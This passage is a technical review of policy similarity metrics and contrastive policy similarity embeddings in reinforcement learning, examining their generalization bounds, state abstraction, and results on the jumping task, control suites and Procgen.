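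The proof must still account for a wrong action, which may take the agent somewhere else. Total disagreement from any state is at most 1/(1 − γ), and Agarwal and colleagues add 2/(1 − γ) for each unit of first-step disagreement. Discounting this addition by γ gives first-step disagreement a total factor of 1 + 2γ/(1 − γ), which equals (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). The Wasserstein term has the same factor, so the sum of the two terms is that factor times *d*\*. Induction on the number of steps completes the proof.

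The 2 is larger than necessary. A wrong action moves probability from some next states to others, and disagreement is never negative, so 1/(1 − γ) would be enough to bound the effect. The same argument then gives a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the theorem, which is 10 instead of 19 when γ is 0.9.

Even so, the guarantee is weak unless the match is very close. Total disagreement can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the published bound is informative only when *d*\* is below 1/(1 + γ), which is about 0.53 for γ = 0.9. In a deterministic setting, one disagreement *t* steps ahead adds γᵗ to the distance, so the two states must call for the same actions for at least seven steps to fall below that threshold. With γ = 0.99, they must agree for at least 69 steps, which is longer than a whole trajectory in the jumping task, so the bound is informative there only for exact matches. The smaller factor raises the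 threshold to 1, which helps at γ = 0.9 but not in the jumping task at γ = 0.99.

Agarwal and colleagues say that no bound of this kind is possible with a π-bisimulation metric. The two agents in the same column are a counterexample, since their distance is zero but their actions differ, and no multiple of zero can cover the disagreement. Full bisimulation can't provide such a bound either. When two actions are almost equally good, a tiny change in reward can swap them, so states that are very close in reward can still have different best actions. Choosing the wrong action then loses almost no reward, and full bisimulation limits that loss. The PSM instead limits the discounted number of wrong actions, and a single one could lose very little reward or all of it.

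The copying scheme is impractical because computing *d*\* requires the new environment's optimal policy. Agarwal and colleagues use the theorem to argue for learning, since copying would work if a network could map new states to the right neighbours from what the agent observes.

### Merging states that share a best action

If we merge all the states at distance zero from one another, we get a smaller environment, which should be easier to solve. This is called state abstraction, and researchers were debating which states an agent can safely merge long before the PSM. Because a human usually had to supply the groupings, Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, proposed finding them automatically from policies. The standard classification of state abstractions comes from Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction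 for MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is an environment with the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities described earlier.) Walsh, Li and Littman also summarise it in a paper on transfer, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*.

They distinguish five schemes for merging states by what the merged states must have in common. They also ask whether the best policy for the merged environment is best for the original, both when the agent plans from a known model and when it uses Q-learning. Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action's value in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

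| Merged states share | Planning finds the optimal policy | Q-learning finds the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | yes | yes |
| Action values under every policy | yes | yes |
| Optimal action values | yes | yes |
| The best action and its value | yes | yes, though the estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | not always | not always |

Merging by best action alone is the coarsest of the five schemes. States that meet any of the stricter conditions also share a best action, so this scheme would merge them too, given a consistent rule for ties. The PSM is a little stricter, because states at distance zero must also agree on later actions. But it places no condition on values, which causes problems.

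A three-state example shows the difference. From the start state, *left* gives no reward and leads to state A, while *right* gives a reward of 1 and leads to state B. In both A and B, the best action is *right*, which ends the episode with a reward of 10 in A and 2 in B. With γ = 0.9, *left* has a value of 9 at the start and *right* has a value of 2.8, so the agent should go left.

A and B call for the same action and then the episode ends, so their PSM distance is 0. If we merge them, Q-learning has to give them a single value *v*, somewhere between 2 and 10 depending on how often the agent visits each. At the start, *left* now seems worth 0.9*v* and *right* 1 + 0.9*v*, so the agent goes right whatever *v* is, and more experience doesn't change this. Merging keeps everything the agent needs to act in A or B, but the agent can no longer tell which of them is worth reaching.

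Walsh and colleagues give a larger example, a grid world in which each state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. The colour and the counter can each take *d* values. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the colour, so a scheme that preserves all the optimal action values has to keep the colour, and the number of merged states grows in proportion to *d*. A scheme that preserves the best action and its value needs only the two positions. A scheme that preserves only the best action needs just the horizontal position. This scheme compresses the states the most, but standard planning on the merged states then gives a suboptimal policy.

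They add that policy search may still work. A policy-search method compares whole policies by their returns, so it doesn't need a value for each merged state. In the three-state example, "go left at the start and right in the merged state" is optimal, and a method that tried it would find that it earns the highest return.

In *Behavior Prior Representation Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zang, Li and colleagues (2022) use this distinction to respond to the 2006 result. They train an encoder to predict the actions in a fixed set of recorded experience, then freeze it and train a policy on its output. This encoder can also give similar representations to states with similar actions but different values. In theory, however, only the policy uses the representation. The algorithm estimates values on the original states, where A and B are still separate, so the misleading average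 never arises. Under idealised assumptions, they prove that the new policy is at least as good as the one that produced the recordings.

The reply works for the theory, but the experiments are less strict. In the simulated robot tasks, the encoder's output replaces the raw state as the input to the whole learning algorithm, including the part that estimates values. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions forbid this, but report that the representation is useful for estimating values in practice. Agents with the pretrained encoder learned faster. So the failure that Li and colleagues identified can happen but doesn't always, perhaps because a neural network rarely merges two states completely.

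Zang and colleagues also give a counterexample to their own method, in which the recorded actions are a poor guide to the optimal ones. In state *s*₀, action *a*₀ ends the episode with no reward and *a*₁ leads to *s*₁, where *a*₀ gives a reward of 1 and *a*₁ gives none. The optimal policy takes *a*₁ and then *a*₀, for a return of 1. But the recordings contain both actions equally often in each state, so the encoder may merge the states. If it does, a policy must choose *a*₀ with the same probability *p* in both, and its expected return without discounting is *p*(1 − *p*). This is at most 0.25, the same as choosing at random. Using values from the original states doesn't help, because no policy on the merged state can do better. An exact PSM would have kept the two states apart because their optimal actions differ, so the failure comes from the quality of the policy used to compare them.

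### Can a reward-based distance be repaired?

One possible fix is to compare state-action pairs, so that *right* in one environment can match *left* in another. We could then measure the distance between two states by pairing each action in one state with its closest counterpart in the other and taking the largest mismatch. This would handle the mirror-image jumping game, where the PSM fails.

It doesn't fix the example with *x*₀ and *y*₀, however. With the same numbers, the state distances are 3.8 for the pair with the same solution and 2.9 for the pair without it, the same as under π\*-bisimulation. The freedom to match actions even does some harm, because the method pairs the right action in *x*₀ with the wrong action in *y*₀. The right action in *x*₀ has a reward of 1, which is closer to the wrong action's reward of 0 in *y*₀ than to the right action's reward of 3.

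Another approach is to design the distance for comparisons between environments from the start. Walsh and colleagues suggest that replacing exact merging with a bisimulation metric could limit the loss in value when an agent carries an abstraction to a new environment. The guarantee derived earlier, a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ), has this form, and it applies across environments that share a set of actions. But it is uninformative when the matched states are too far apart. The distance between *x*₀ and *y*₀ is 3.8, so the guarantee allows a single borrowed action to lose 7.6, which is more than the maximum of 5.7 that can be earned from *y*₀, although the borrowed action in fact loses nothing.

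Dividing the rewards in each environment by the largest one there would make the two environments identical and reduce the distance between *x*₀ and *y*₀ to 0. But in the jumping task, every environment already gives a reward of 1 per pixel, so rescaling changes nothing and π\*-bisimulation still matches the agents by column.

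## How does a neural network learn an embedding from the distance?

After computing the PSM between training states, Agarwal and colleagues train a neural network to give similar vectors to states that are close under this metric. They call the procedure contrastive metric embedding. It works with any distance between states, and with the PSM it produces a policy similarity embedding (PSE).

### Contrastive learning

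Contrastive learning trains a network by pairing each input with one other that should be similar to it (a positive pair) and with several that should not be (negative pairs). Training moves the vectors in the positive pair closer together and those in the negative pairs further apart. Without the negative pairs, the network could give every input the same vector.

Agarwal and colleagues adapted SimCLR, a contrastive method for images from 2020. In SimCLR, a positive pair is two altered copies of one picture, perhaps cropped or recoloured differently, and the negatives come from other pictures. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

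$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

This is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Their lengths make no difference. If the positive pair has similarity *s*⁺ and the negative pairs have similarities *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\lambda s^+}}{e^{\lambda s^+} + \sum_k e^{\lambda s_k}}$$

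The fraction is the positive pair's share of a total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1. The number 1/λ is called the temperature. Suppose the positive pair has a cosine of 0.9 and a negative pair has 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the positive term is about 1.5 times the negative one. At a temperature of 0.1, it is about 55 times as large, so a negative pair has much effect on the loss only if its cosine is close to the positive pair's or higher.

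### From distances to a loss

In place of two copies of one picture, Agarwal and colleagues use two states from different environments that call for the same behaviour. Training repeats these steps:

1. Sample two training environments, 𝒳 and 𝒴.
2. Take the states on an optimal trajectory from each. Call these sets *X*′ and *Y*′.
3. Compute the PSM between every state in *X*′ and every state in *Y*′.
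4. Turn each distance into a similarity, Γ(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*d*\*(*x*, *y*)/β), which is 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.
5. Pair each state *y* in *Y*′ with its nearest match in *X*′, written *x̃*ᵧ.
6. Compute the loss below for each *y* and take the average.
7. Multiply the average by a coefficient, add it to the agent's main loss and adjust the network's weights.

With *s*_θ(*x*, *y*) for the cosine similarity between *z*_θ(*x*) and *z*_θ(*y*), the loss for a state *y* is

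$$\ell_\theta(y) = -\log \frac{\Gamma(\tilde x_y, y)\, e^{\lambda s_\theta(\tilde x_y, y)}}{\Gamma(\tilde x_y, y)\, e^{\lambda s_\theta(\tilde x_y, y)} + \sum_{x' \ne \tilde x_y} \big(1 - \Gamma(x', y)\big)\, e^{\lambda s_\theta(x', y)}}$$

The main loss in the jumping task is an imitation loss, which trains the network to reproduce the optimal actions. In other tasks it can be a reinforcement-learning loss. The policy and the embedding share most of the network, so training the embedding also changes the features the agent uses to choose its actions.

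The factor 1 − Γ keeps training from pushing away states that match just as well as the chosen positive. SimCLR mostly doesn't have this problem. Once an agent in the jumping task has cleared the obstacle, it only needs to go right, so all such states are at distance zero from one another. The procedure picks one of them as the positive match and, without the factor, would treat the others as negatives. They have Γ = 1, so their factor is 0 and they drop out of the sum.

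This example compares a state three steps before the jump with three states from another task. It uses γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.5, and assumes that an untrained network's embeddings mostly reflect appearance. The cosines and the temperature are invented.

| State in the other task | PSM distance | Cosine before training | 1 − Γ, β = 0.01 | 1 − Γ, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps before the jump | 0 | 0.6 | (positive) | (positive) |
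| 4 steps before the jump | 1.39 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| past the obstacle | 0.73 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

With β = 0.01, the three terms are 3.32, 4.95 and 4.06. The positive pair's share is 27% and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the cosines to 0.95, 0.1 and −0.1, the share rises to 77% and the loss falls to 0.27. With β = 1, the loss before training is 1.01, because both negatives have smaller weights.

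Counterintuitively, the factor Γ on the positive pair makes the procedure pull poor matches together harder than good ones. The pull is proportional to 1 minus the pair's share, and a poor match has a small Γ, which makes its share smaller.

Some positive matches are bad. Suppose one trajectory reaches its take-off point after 20 steps and the other after 30. The state 30 steps before the jump has no exact counterpart in the shorter run-up. With γ = 0.99, its distance is at least 1.56 to every state before the other agent's jump but only 0.74 to the states past the obstacle, so one of those becomes its positive match. This doesn't harm the policy, since both states call for *right*, but the network is trained to place a state well short of the obstacle near one past it.

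### What β does

The similarity Γ depends only on the ratio of the distance to β, so β sets how far apart two states can be and still count as alike.

| PSM distance | Γ, β = 0.01 | Γ, β = 0.1 | Γ, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1 | practically 0 | 0.00005 | 0.37 |

For the jumping task, Agarwal and colleagues use β = 0.01. With γ = 0.99 and trajectories of 57 states, the formulas worked out earlier put two states either at distance 0 or at least 0.57 apart, ignoring the ends of episodes. At a distance of 0.57, Γ is about 10⁻²⁵, so the graded metric has become a yes-or-no label for whether two states call for the same actions throughout.

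That is probably an advantage in this game, where the non-zero distances are a poor guide to how many steps apart two agents are. But it also makes the procedure less tolerant of errors in the computed distances. If an imperfect policy puts two equivalent states 0.05 apart instead of 0, Γ drops to 0.007, and the procedure pushes them apart at nearly full strength unless they are each other's nearest match. A larger β makes the procedure more tolerant, but if β is very large, every Γ is close to 1, so the negatives vanish from the sum and nothing keeps the vectors apart.

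### Matching the distances directly

There is a more literal way to learn from a metric, which is to make the distance between two vectors equal the distance between the two states. The loss for a pair is then

$$\big(\|z_\theta(x) - z_\theta(y)\|_2 - d(x,y)\big)^2$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. An encoder that reduces this to zero for every pair is called an isometric embedding, and *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* describes five methods for reward-based distances as variations on the idea. It would suit an agent that has to decide whether to ask for help, because the distance to the nearest known state would be an estimate of *d*\* itself.

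Agarwal and colleagues tested each loss with both the PSM and π\*-bisimulation. They trained agents on 18 jumping tasks spread widely over the grid of obstacle positions and floor heights, and tested them on the other 268. During training, they altered the images at random (data augmentation). The figures are the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs.

| Distance | Contrastive loss | Distance matching |
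|---|---|---|
| PSM | 87.0% | 17.5% |
| π\*-bisimulation | 23.1% | 41.4% |

In this table, the better distance depends on the loss, and vice versa. The PSM beats π\*-bisimulation by 64 percentage points with the contrastive loss but loses to it by 24 with distance matching. *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning using Policy Similarity Embeddings* (Agarwal, 2021), a blog post about the work, reports 50.7% for augmentation with no metric, so three of the four combinations did worse than leaving the metric out.

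The shape of the two distances may explain part of this. (This argument is based on the formulas for the jumping task and doesn't come from Agarwal and colleagues.) Under π\*-bisimulation, states with *a* and *b* pixels left to the edge are |γᵃ − γᵇ|/(1 − γ) apart. These are distances between points on a line, so the network can match all of them with a single number that depends on the agent's column. The agent can't use that number to decide when to jump, but the network can learn it without losing the information needed for that decision.

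The PSM's distances can't be matched in this way, however many dimensions the embedding has. A state *i* steps before its jump is γⁱ from any state past the obstacle, and γⁱ + γʲ from a state *j* steps before its jump if *i* and *j* differ. The state past the obstacle must therefore lie on the straight line between the other two. With three different distances to the jump, each of the three states would have to be on the opposite side of that point from the other two, which is impossible. The network can only approximate the distances, and a squared error spread over all pairs puts little weight on the pairs that matter. If each trajectory has 20 states before the jump, only 20 of the 400 pairs among them are exact matches.

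The contrastive loss needs much less from the metric, mainly the right nearest neighbour for each state. The PSM provides this. Under π\*-bisimulation, the nearest neighbour is the state in the same column, which often calls for a different action. The contrastive loss then pulls together states that the agent must tell apart, which would explain why it does worse than distance matching with this metric.

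Two-dimensional plots of the learned representations fit this account. Agarwal reports that PSEs cluster states at the same distance from the obstacle, whichever task they come from. Distance matching and π\*-bisimulation don't, which he thinks is probably why they generalize poorly.

These results come from a single game and one choice of training tasks, so another game might give a different ordering. Later work also gives reason to doubt that distance matching teaches a network much. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) tested the five reward-based methods on six simulated robot tasks. It trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, while an ordinary agent collected the data, and checked whether the encoder gave similar vectors to observations that differed only in irrelevant noise. The metric loss helped somewhat, but less than training the encoder to predict its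 own next representation, and adding the metric loss to that prediction loss generally didn't improve the result further. The study didn't include the PSM or a contrastive loss, so it doesn't challenge the 87% result. It does suggest that an agent's success with a metric in its training loss is weak evidence that the metric was responsible.

### Why a cosine is not a distance

To judge how unfamiliar a state is, an agent must find the right neighbour and know how far away it is. The contrastive loss was not designed to provide that distance. The formula doesn't assign a particular cosine to each value of *d*\*. Training only raises the match's cosine relative to those of the other states, and their final values depend on the temperature, the number of negatives and the length of training. At β = 0.01, pairs 0.6 and 2 apart count as equally bad matches, so the network doesn't learn which pair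 is closer either.

Text embeddings have the same problem. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) discusses a warning that cosine similarity is uncalibrated and that a threshold learned for one model may not suit another. In response, it calibrates cosines against human similarity ratings. For a PSE, one could calibrate cosines against *d*\* on pairs of training states, where *d*\* is known. With β = 0.01, though, calibration may recover little beyond whether two states match.

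*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) raises a more basic worry, that cosines can be arbitrary under some training methods. These methods fix the products of vectors (the numerator of the cosine formula) but leave the vectors free to vary in other ways. A PSE largely avoids this problem because its loss contains the cosine itself. Cosines measured in the layer from which the policy picks its actions could still be arbitrary.

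Turning a cosine into a distance also takes care, because the obvious choice, 1 minus the cosine, violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the two 45° steps add up to 0.59, while the direct distance from 0° to 90° is 1. The angle satisfies the inequality, as does the Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to length 1.

Calibration on training pairs would still leave most states uncovered, because the loss applies only to states on the optimal trajectories of the training environments. It does not constrain where the network places the states an agent can reach by making a mistake and leaving those trajectories, or any state in a new environment. The network still produces a vector for each of these states, and some training state is still the nearest to it. The theorem about copied actions does not guarantee that this is the right state to copy, because it assumes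 that the agent finds neighbours with the exact *d*\*, and no result bounds how far the network's choice may be from that.

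## How well did the embeddings generalize in the original experiments?

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues reported results on the jumping task, a version of it with coloured obstacles, a linear control problem and a set of simulated robots in front of changing backgrounds. All of these tests measured zero-shot generalization, which is how well the agent performs in environments it never saw in training, with no further learning there. They therefore tested only indirectly whether the trained network finds the right neighbours for new states.

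### The jumping task on three grids

The 286 jumping tasks form a grid of obstacle positions and floor heights. An agent trains on 18 tasks and is tested on the other 268. Agarwal and colleagues chose the 18 in three ways. In the "wide" grid, they are spread out, so most test tasks lie between training tasks. In the "narrow" grid, they are close together, so most test tasks lie outside the range the agent has seen. In the "random" grid, they are chosen at random.

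*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses "interpolation" for testing inside the training range and "extrapolation" for testing outside it. According to the survey, a test gets harder as more factors fall outside the range. On the narrow grid, a task's obstacle position, floor height or both can fall outside it.

The augmentation in these experiments was random convolution, which passes each training image through a randomly chosen filter. The filter changes shades and textures but leaves every shape in place. The table gives Agarwal's figures for the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs, with standard deviations in brackets. "Regularization" means penalising large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network during training, two standard ways to limit memorising.

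| Grid | Regularization | PSEs | Augmentation | Augmentation and π\*-bisimulation | Augmentation and PSEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 17.2 (2.2) | 33.6 (10.0) | 50.7 (24.2) | 41.4 (17.6) | 87.0 (10.1) |
| Narrow | 10.2 (4.6) | 9.3 (5.3) | 33.7 (11.8) | 17.4 (6.7) | 52.4 (5.8) |
| Random | 9.3 (5.4) | 37.7 (10.4) | 71.3 (15.6) | 33.4 (15.6) | 83.4 (10.1) |

On the wide grid, adding PSEs to augmentation raises the average from about 136 solved tasks to about 233. With 100 runs, the standard error of each average is a tenth of the standard deviation, or at most 2.4 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap of 36 points. The results also vary less between runs. With augmentation alone, some runs did far better than others on the same 18 training tasks, which is what we would expect if some networks learned when to jump and others memorised where to jump.

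PSEs without augmentation did worse than augmentation without PSEs on all three grids, so the best results in the table needed both. The two probably help in different ways. Augmentation gives the network endless variations on each screen, but it doesn't teach the network that a screen with a low floor and one with a high floor require the same jump. The metric provides that link between tasks, though it has only 18 tasks to draw on.

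Adding the reward-based distance to augmentation made the results worse on every grid. The largest loss was 38 points, on the random grid. This fits the earlier observation that π\*-bisimulation matches agents by their column on the screen.

### What happened outside the training range

Of the three grids, the narrow one is closest to the situation of an agent in unfamiliar territory, and the results there were much weaker. Without augmentation, PSEs solved 9.3% of the test tasks and regularization solved 10.2%, so the metric gave no benefit. With augmentation, PSEs raised the average from 33.7% to 52.4%, but that still left about 128 of the 268 tasks unsolved.

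Agarwal and colleagues mapped which tasks the agents solved, and on the narrow grid the successes are close to the training tasks. The same take-off distance works in all 286 tasks, so an agent that had fully learned to measure its distance from the obstacle would do as well far from the training tasks as near them. These agents seem to have learned something that matches the jumping rule near the training tasks but gradually departs from it further away.

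Even in the far corner of the task grid, the exact PSM puts the states around the take-off point, where a mistake ends in a crash, at distance zero from their counterparts in the training tasks. The agent fails there even though these states are completely familiar by this measure.

So a distance of zero means only that some training state has the right action to copy. The network may still fail to find that state, as it often did on the narrow grid. An agent deciding whether to ask for help needs to know both whether such a state exists and whether the network will find it. With only the exact PSM, it would continue confidently in tasks it was about to fail.

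### Computing the metric from a bad policy

All of these results used distances computed from optimal policies. To test how much that mattered, Agarwal and colleagues also computed distances from policies that took the wrong action with a fixed probability. The agent still learned by imitating the optimal actions, so the errors entered only through the distances. Generalization stayed close to its best level with error rates of up to 40%, but suffered when the policy was uniformly random, which with two actions means an error rate of 50%.

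The definition of the metric helps explain this apparent robustness, though the following calculation doesn't come from Agarwal and colleagues. A policy with an error rate of 40% picks *right* with probability 0.6 and *jump* with probability 0.4 when it should go right. Where two states call for the same action, the total variation distance is still 0. Where they call for different actions, it is 0.2 instead of 1. If we compare the agents along the same trajectories as before, every distance therefore shrinks to a fifth of its old value.

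With γ = 0.99, the smallest non-zero distance then falls from 0.57 to about 0.11. At β = 0.01, that still gives a similarity Γ of only about 0.00001, so the labels used in the loss are almost the same as with a perfect policy. At an error rate of 50%, every state has the same action probabilities, so all the distances are zero and the metric doesn't distinguish between states.

The experiment shows that the method tolerates errors that occur at the same rate everywhere, but a trained policy's errors are usually less uniform. The policy might always jump a step early in one task and on time in another, and then the metric would pair states that are a step apart. By the earlier calculation, a single early jump can separate two equivalent states by about 1.5 when γ is 0.9. Such a policy could distort the metric more than uniform errors at a 40% rate, even if it made far fewer errors.

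### When colour decides the action

Random convolution helps in the ordinary jumping task because color is irrelevant there. Agarwal and colleagues also built a version where color matters, in which the agent must jump over red obstacles but strike green ones.

Augmentation works against the agent here. The random filters keep changing the obstacle's colour, so the agent learns to ignore colour, even though colour now determines the correct action. An agent that can't tell the obstacles apart and always goes right solves every green task and no red one. With augmentation alone, agents solved only 6.2% of the red test tasks, compared with 37.9% with PSEs.

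The metric separates states by colour only when colour affects which actions are called for, so nobody has to decide in advance which features are relevant. Suppose one agent is three steps short of the take-off point for a red obstacle, and another is in the same place before a green one. The red obstacle calls for *right, right, right, jump* and the green one for *right* throughout. Only the fourth action differs, so with γ = 0.9 the distance between the agents is 0.9³, or about 0.73, if we ignore the end of the episode. If both obstacles are red, the distance is zero, even if the floor heights differ.

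This is probably the paper's best evidence that comparing actions does something that altering images can't. Augmentation needs a person who knows which changes are harmless. The PSM instead needs a good policy for the training tasks, which may be easier or harder to get depending on the problem.

But 37.9% still leaves more than three-fifths of the red tasks unsolved. The 87% result on the ordinary wide grid depended heavily on a kind of augmentation that a designer can't safely use when unsure whether colour matters.

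### Misleading numbers and moving backgrounds

In the linear control problem, the agent has to steer a simple system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and the action. It observes the values it needs, along with many distractors that also depend on the state, but in a different way in each environment. For example, a distractor might always be double the true value in one training environment. A controller that halved the distractor would work perfectly there, but it would push the wrong way in a new environment where the same distractor was the negative of the true value.

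The PSM assigns a distance of zero to observations of the same underlying state, because they call for the same controls now and later regardless of the distractors. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much worse each learned controller performed than an ideal one that knows the true state. The gap was about 0.03 with the PSM and between 25 and 33 with the other methods.

The difference is roughly a thousandfold, but the problem is unusually favorable to the metric. Standard formulas give the optimal controller for a linear system, so the distances contain no errors, and the agent sees lists of numbers rather than images. The result shows that good matches can remove misleading features, but it provides little evidence about how well a network would find such matches from pixels.

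The remaining test did use pixels. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds video backgrounds, colour changes and camera movements to a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. Agarwal and colleagues used only the video backgrounds. They trained agents with two videos and tested them with 30 new ones, using five random seeds for each method. They compared results with and without PSEs for DrQ, a strong method that trains on randomly cropped copies of each image. On walker-walk, in which a two-legged figure must learn to walk, DrQ scored 549 out of a possible 1,000 without PSEs and 789 with them.

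Stone and colleagues found that agents trained without distractions lost half their score when an unseen video made up less than a tenth of the blended background. In their tests on walker-walk without distractions, DrQ averaged 711. An agent with PSEs therefore did about as well in front of unseen videos as DrQ did against a plain background. However, the DrQ average, also from five seeds, had a standard error of 171, so scores on this task vary a lot from run to run and the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

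Two training videos is also very few. Stone and colleagues found that performance on unseen videos improves with the number of training videos and then levels off. An agent trained on twenty videos might have less to gain from PSEs, because it would already have learned from their variety to ignore the background.

The suite's combined benchmark is much harder. With four background videos and mild changes of colour and camera position, all fixed within each episode, DrQ's average over six tasks fell from 808 to 166. It kept about a fifth of its score, whereas it would have kept about a third if the three distractions had acted independently. We can't infer from the PSE result for backgrounds alone how the method would cope with all three.

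### How demanding were the tests?

One weakness is that Agarwal and colleagues tuned their settings for the jumping task on tasks that were also in the test set. Their validation set consisted of unseen tasks next to the training tasks of the wide grid (54 according to the paper's text, 56 according to its captions). But the 18 training tasks and 268 test tasks already add up to all 286 tasks, which leaves none for a separate validation set.

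We can bound how much this inflates the main comparison. Suppose the agents with augmentation and PSEs solved all 54 validation tasks, and the agents with augmentation alone solved none. Their averages on the other 214 tasks would then be about 84% and 63%, so even in this extreme case, a large gap remains on tasks not used for tuning. The problem matters more if we want to use the method in truly new situations, because the agent would have no sample of them to tune on.

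A deeper limitation of the robot test is that Stone and colleagues varied only the backgrounds and kept the physics the same. A walker with its left leg forward and its body tilting needs the same forces whatever video plays behind it, so the states that the PSM matches are nearly the same physical state in front of two different pictures. One could produce such pairs without comparing future actions, by putting the simulator in a given pose and changing the video.

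A reward-based distance would also pair equal poses. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* proves that the exact bisimulation metric is zero between observations that differ only in irrelevant noise. The gain on walker-walk could therefore have come from pairing equal poses by any method, so it isn't evidence that comparing actions works better than comparing rewards. The jumping task does provide such evidence, because the two distances produce different pairs there.

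According to the same study, most tests of behavioural metrics check only unseen distractions, so they don't separate two abilities. An agent might score well with new background videos because it carries over what it learned, or because it is better at learning with any moving background. Kirk and colleagues describe the usual way to separate these, which is to subtract the test score from the training score. They recommend reporting this gap alongside the test score, since an agent that acts at random everywhere has a gap of zero.

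The jumping task is more demanding because the layout of the screen changes, though the way the agent moves doesn't. *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (2023), which rebuilt the game for its own experiments, describes a jump that always goes 15 pixels up and 15 down along a diagonal, and obstacles that vary only in horizontal position and height off the ground. One take-off distance therefore works everywhere. If some obstacles were taller, the agent would have to adjust its take-off to what it saw, and a screen that called for *jump* could look almost the same as a training screen that called for *right*.

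Few benchmarks at the time would have filled this gap. Kirk and colleagues counted 55 environments suitable for testing zero-shot generalization. The starting states varied in 42, but the dynamics, which determine what each action does, varied in only 19. They suggest that dynamics varied less often because rearranging objects or changing how a simulator draws them is generally easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

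The tests are also alike in that nearly every important state in a new environment has an exact match in training. Suppose a jumping task had two obstacles, and the agent had trained only on tasks with one. For a state three steps before the first jump, the best training match would call for the same actions until the second jump, where the two would differ. If the second jump were 30 steps away, the distance would be 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, ignoring the ends of episodes. At β = 0.01, the contrastive loss treats that as no match at all, although copying the training state's actions would get the agent safely over the first obstacle. Real environments are likely to offer many partial matches of this kind, and the 2021 experiments provide very little evidence about how the embeddings handle them.

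## Did the gains hold in other tasks and with other measures of action similarity?

Partial matches are normal in Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with program-generated levels. The levels of a game share its rules and goals but differ in layout, backgrounds and the number of projectiles, so a new level seldom requires the same long sequence of actions as an old one. In a separate group's tests on Procgen, PSEs lowered the agent's scores in most of the games.

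### The Procgen comparison

Mazoure, MacAlpine and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL*, which introduced a competing method, CTRL. They added both methods to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm. Each agent trained on 200 levels of a game for 8 million steps and then played levels it had never seen. The table shows average scores over ten runs for four of the games. The PSE column headings give the policies used to compute the distances.

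| Game | PPO alone | PSEs, pretrained policies | PSEs, random policies | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 8.3 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| FruitBot | 12.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 13.3 |
| Heist | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Chaser | 7.2 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 7.1 |

With pretrained policies, PSEs beat plain PPO only in Heist and did worse in 14 of the 16 games. With random policies, they beat PPO in Chaser, Dodgeball and Heist and did worse in 11 games.

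Lack of data doesn't explain this. Mazoure and colleagues trained an expert for each of 40 levels per game, checked that the experts were good, and gave the PSE agent another million steps of the experts' play. In total, PSEs used 21 million more steps per game than CTRL. The researchers who developed PSEs helped adapt their code, which they had only used with a different learning algorithm that does poorly on Procgen. Mazoure and colleagues suggest that the metric itself may be poorly suited to these games.

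The drop in FruitBot score from 12.4 to 1.0 with a uniformly random policy is odd, though. Such a policy makes all the PSM distances zero, so the contrastive loss should be zero too and the agent should do about as well as plain PPO. The distances were therefore probably not zero, perhaps because the adapted code compared sampled actions instead of probabilities. Training would then have pulled arbitrary states together, and the same fault could have added noise to the distances computed from the expert policies. This is a guess from the formulas, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole drop in scores to the metric.

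Mazoure and colleagues also trained agents for only 8 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original Procgen protocol. They chose the shorter run to measure how well agents generalize after learning quickly.

CTRL, which uses neither expert policies nor a formula for distance, beat PPO in 13 of the 16 games. It takes a batch of trajectories from the agent's current policy, encodes a few moments from each (what the agent saw and what it did), and sorts the trajectories into clusters. Training makes the cluster assignments consistent and brings trajectories in neighbouring clusters closer together. Because the trajectories come from the current policy, the clusters change as the agent improves.

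When Mazoure and colleagues removed actions from CTRL's input, its average score fell in 12 of the 16 games. The largest drop was in StarPilot, from 7.7 to 4.9. Most of the other drops were small, and the version without actions had only three runs. Still, the result suggests that the trouble with PSEs on Procgen comes from how they compare actions, since the actions themselves seem informative.

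### When many actions work equally well

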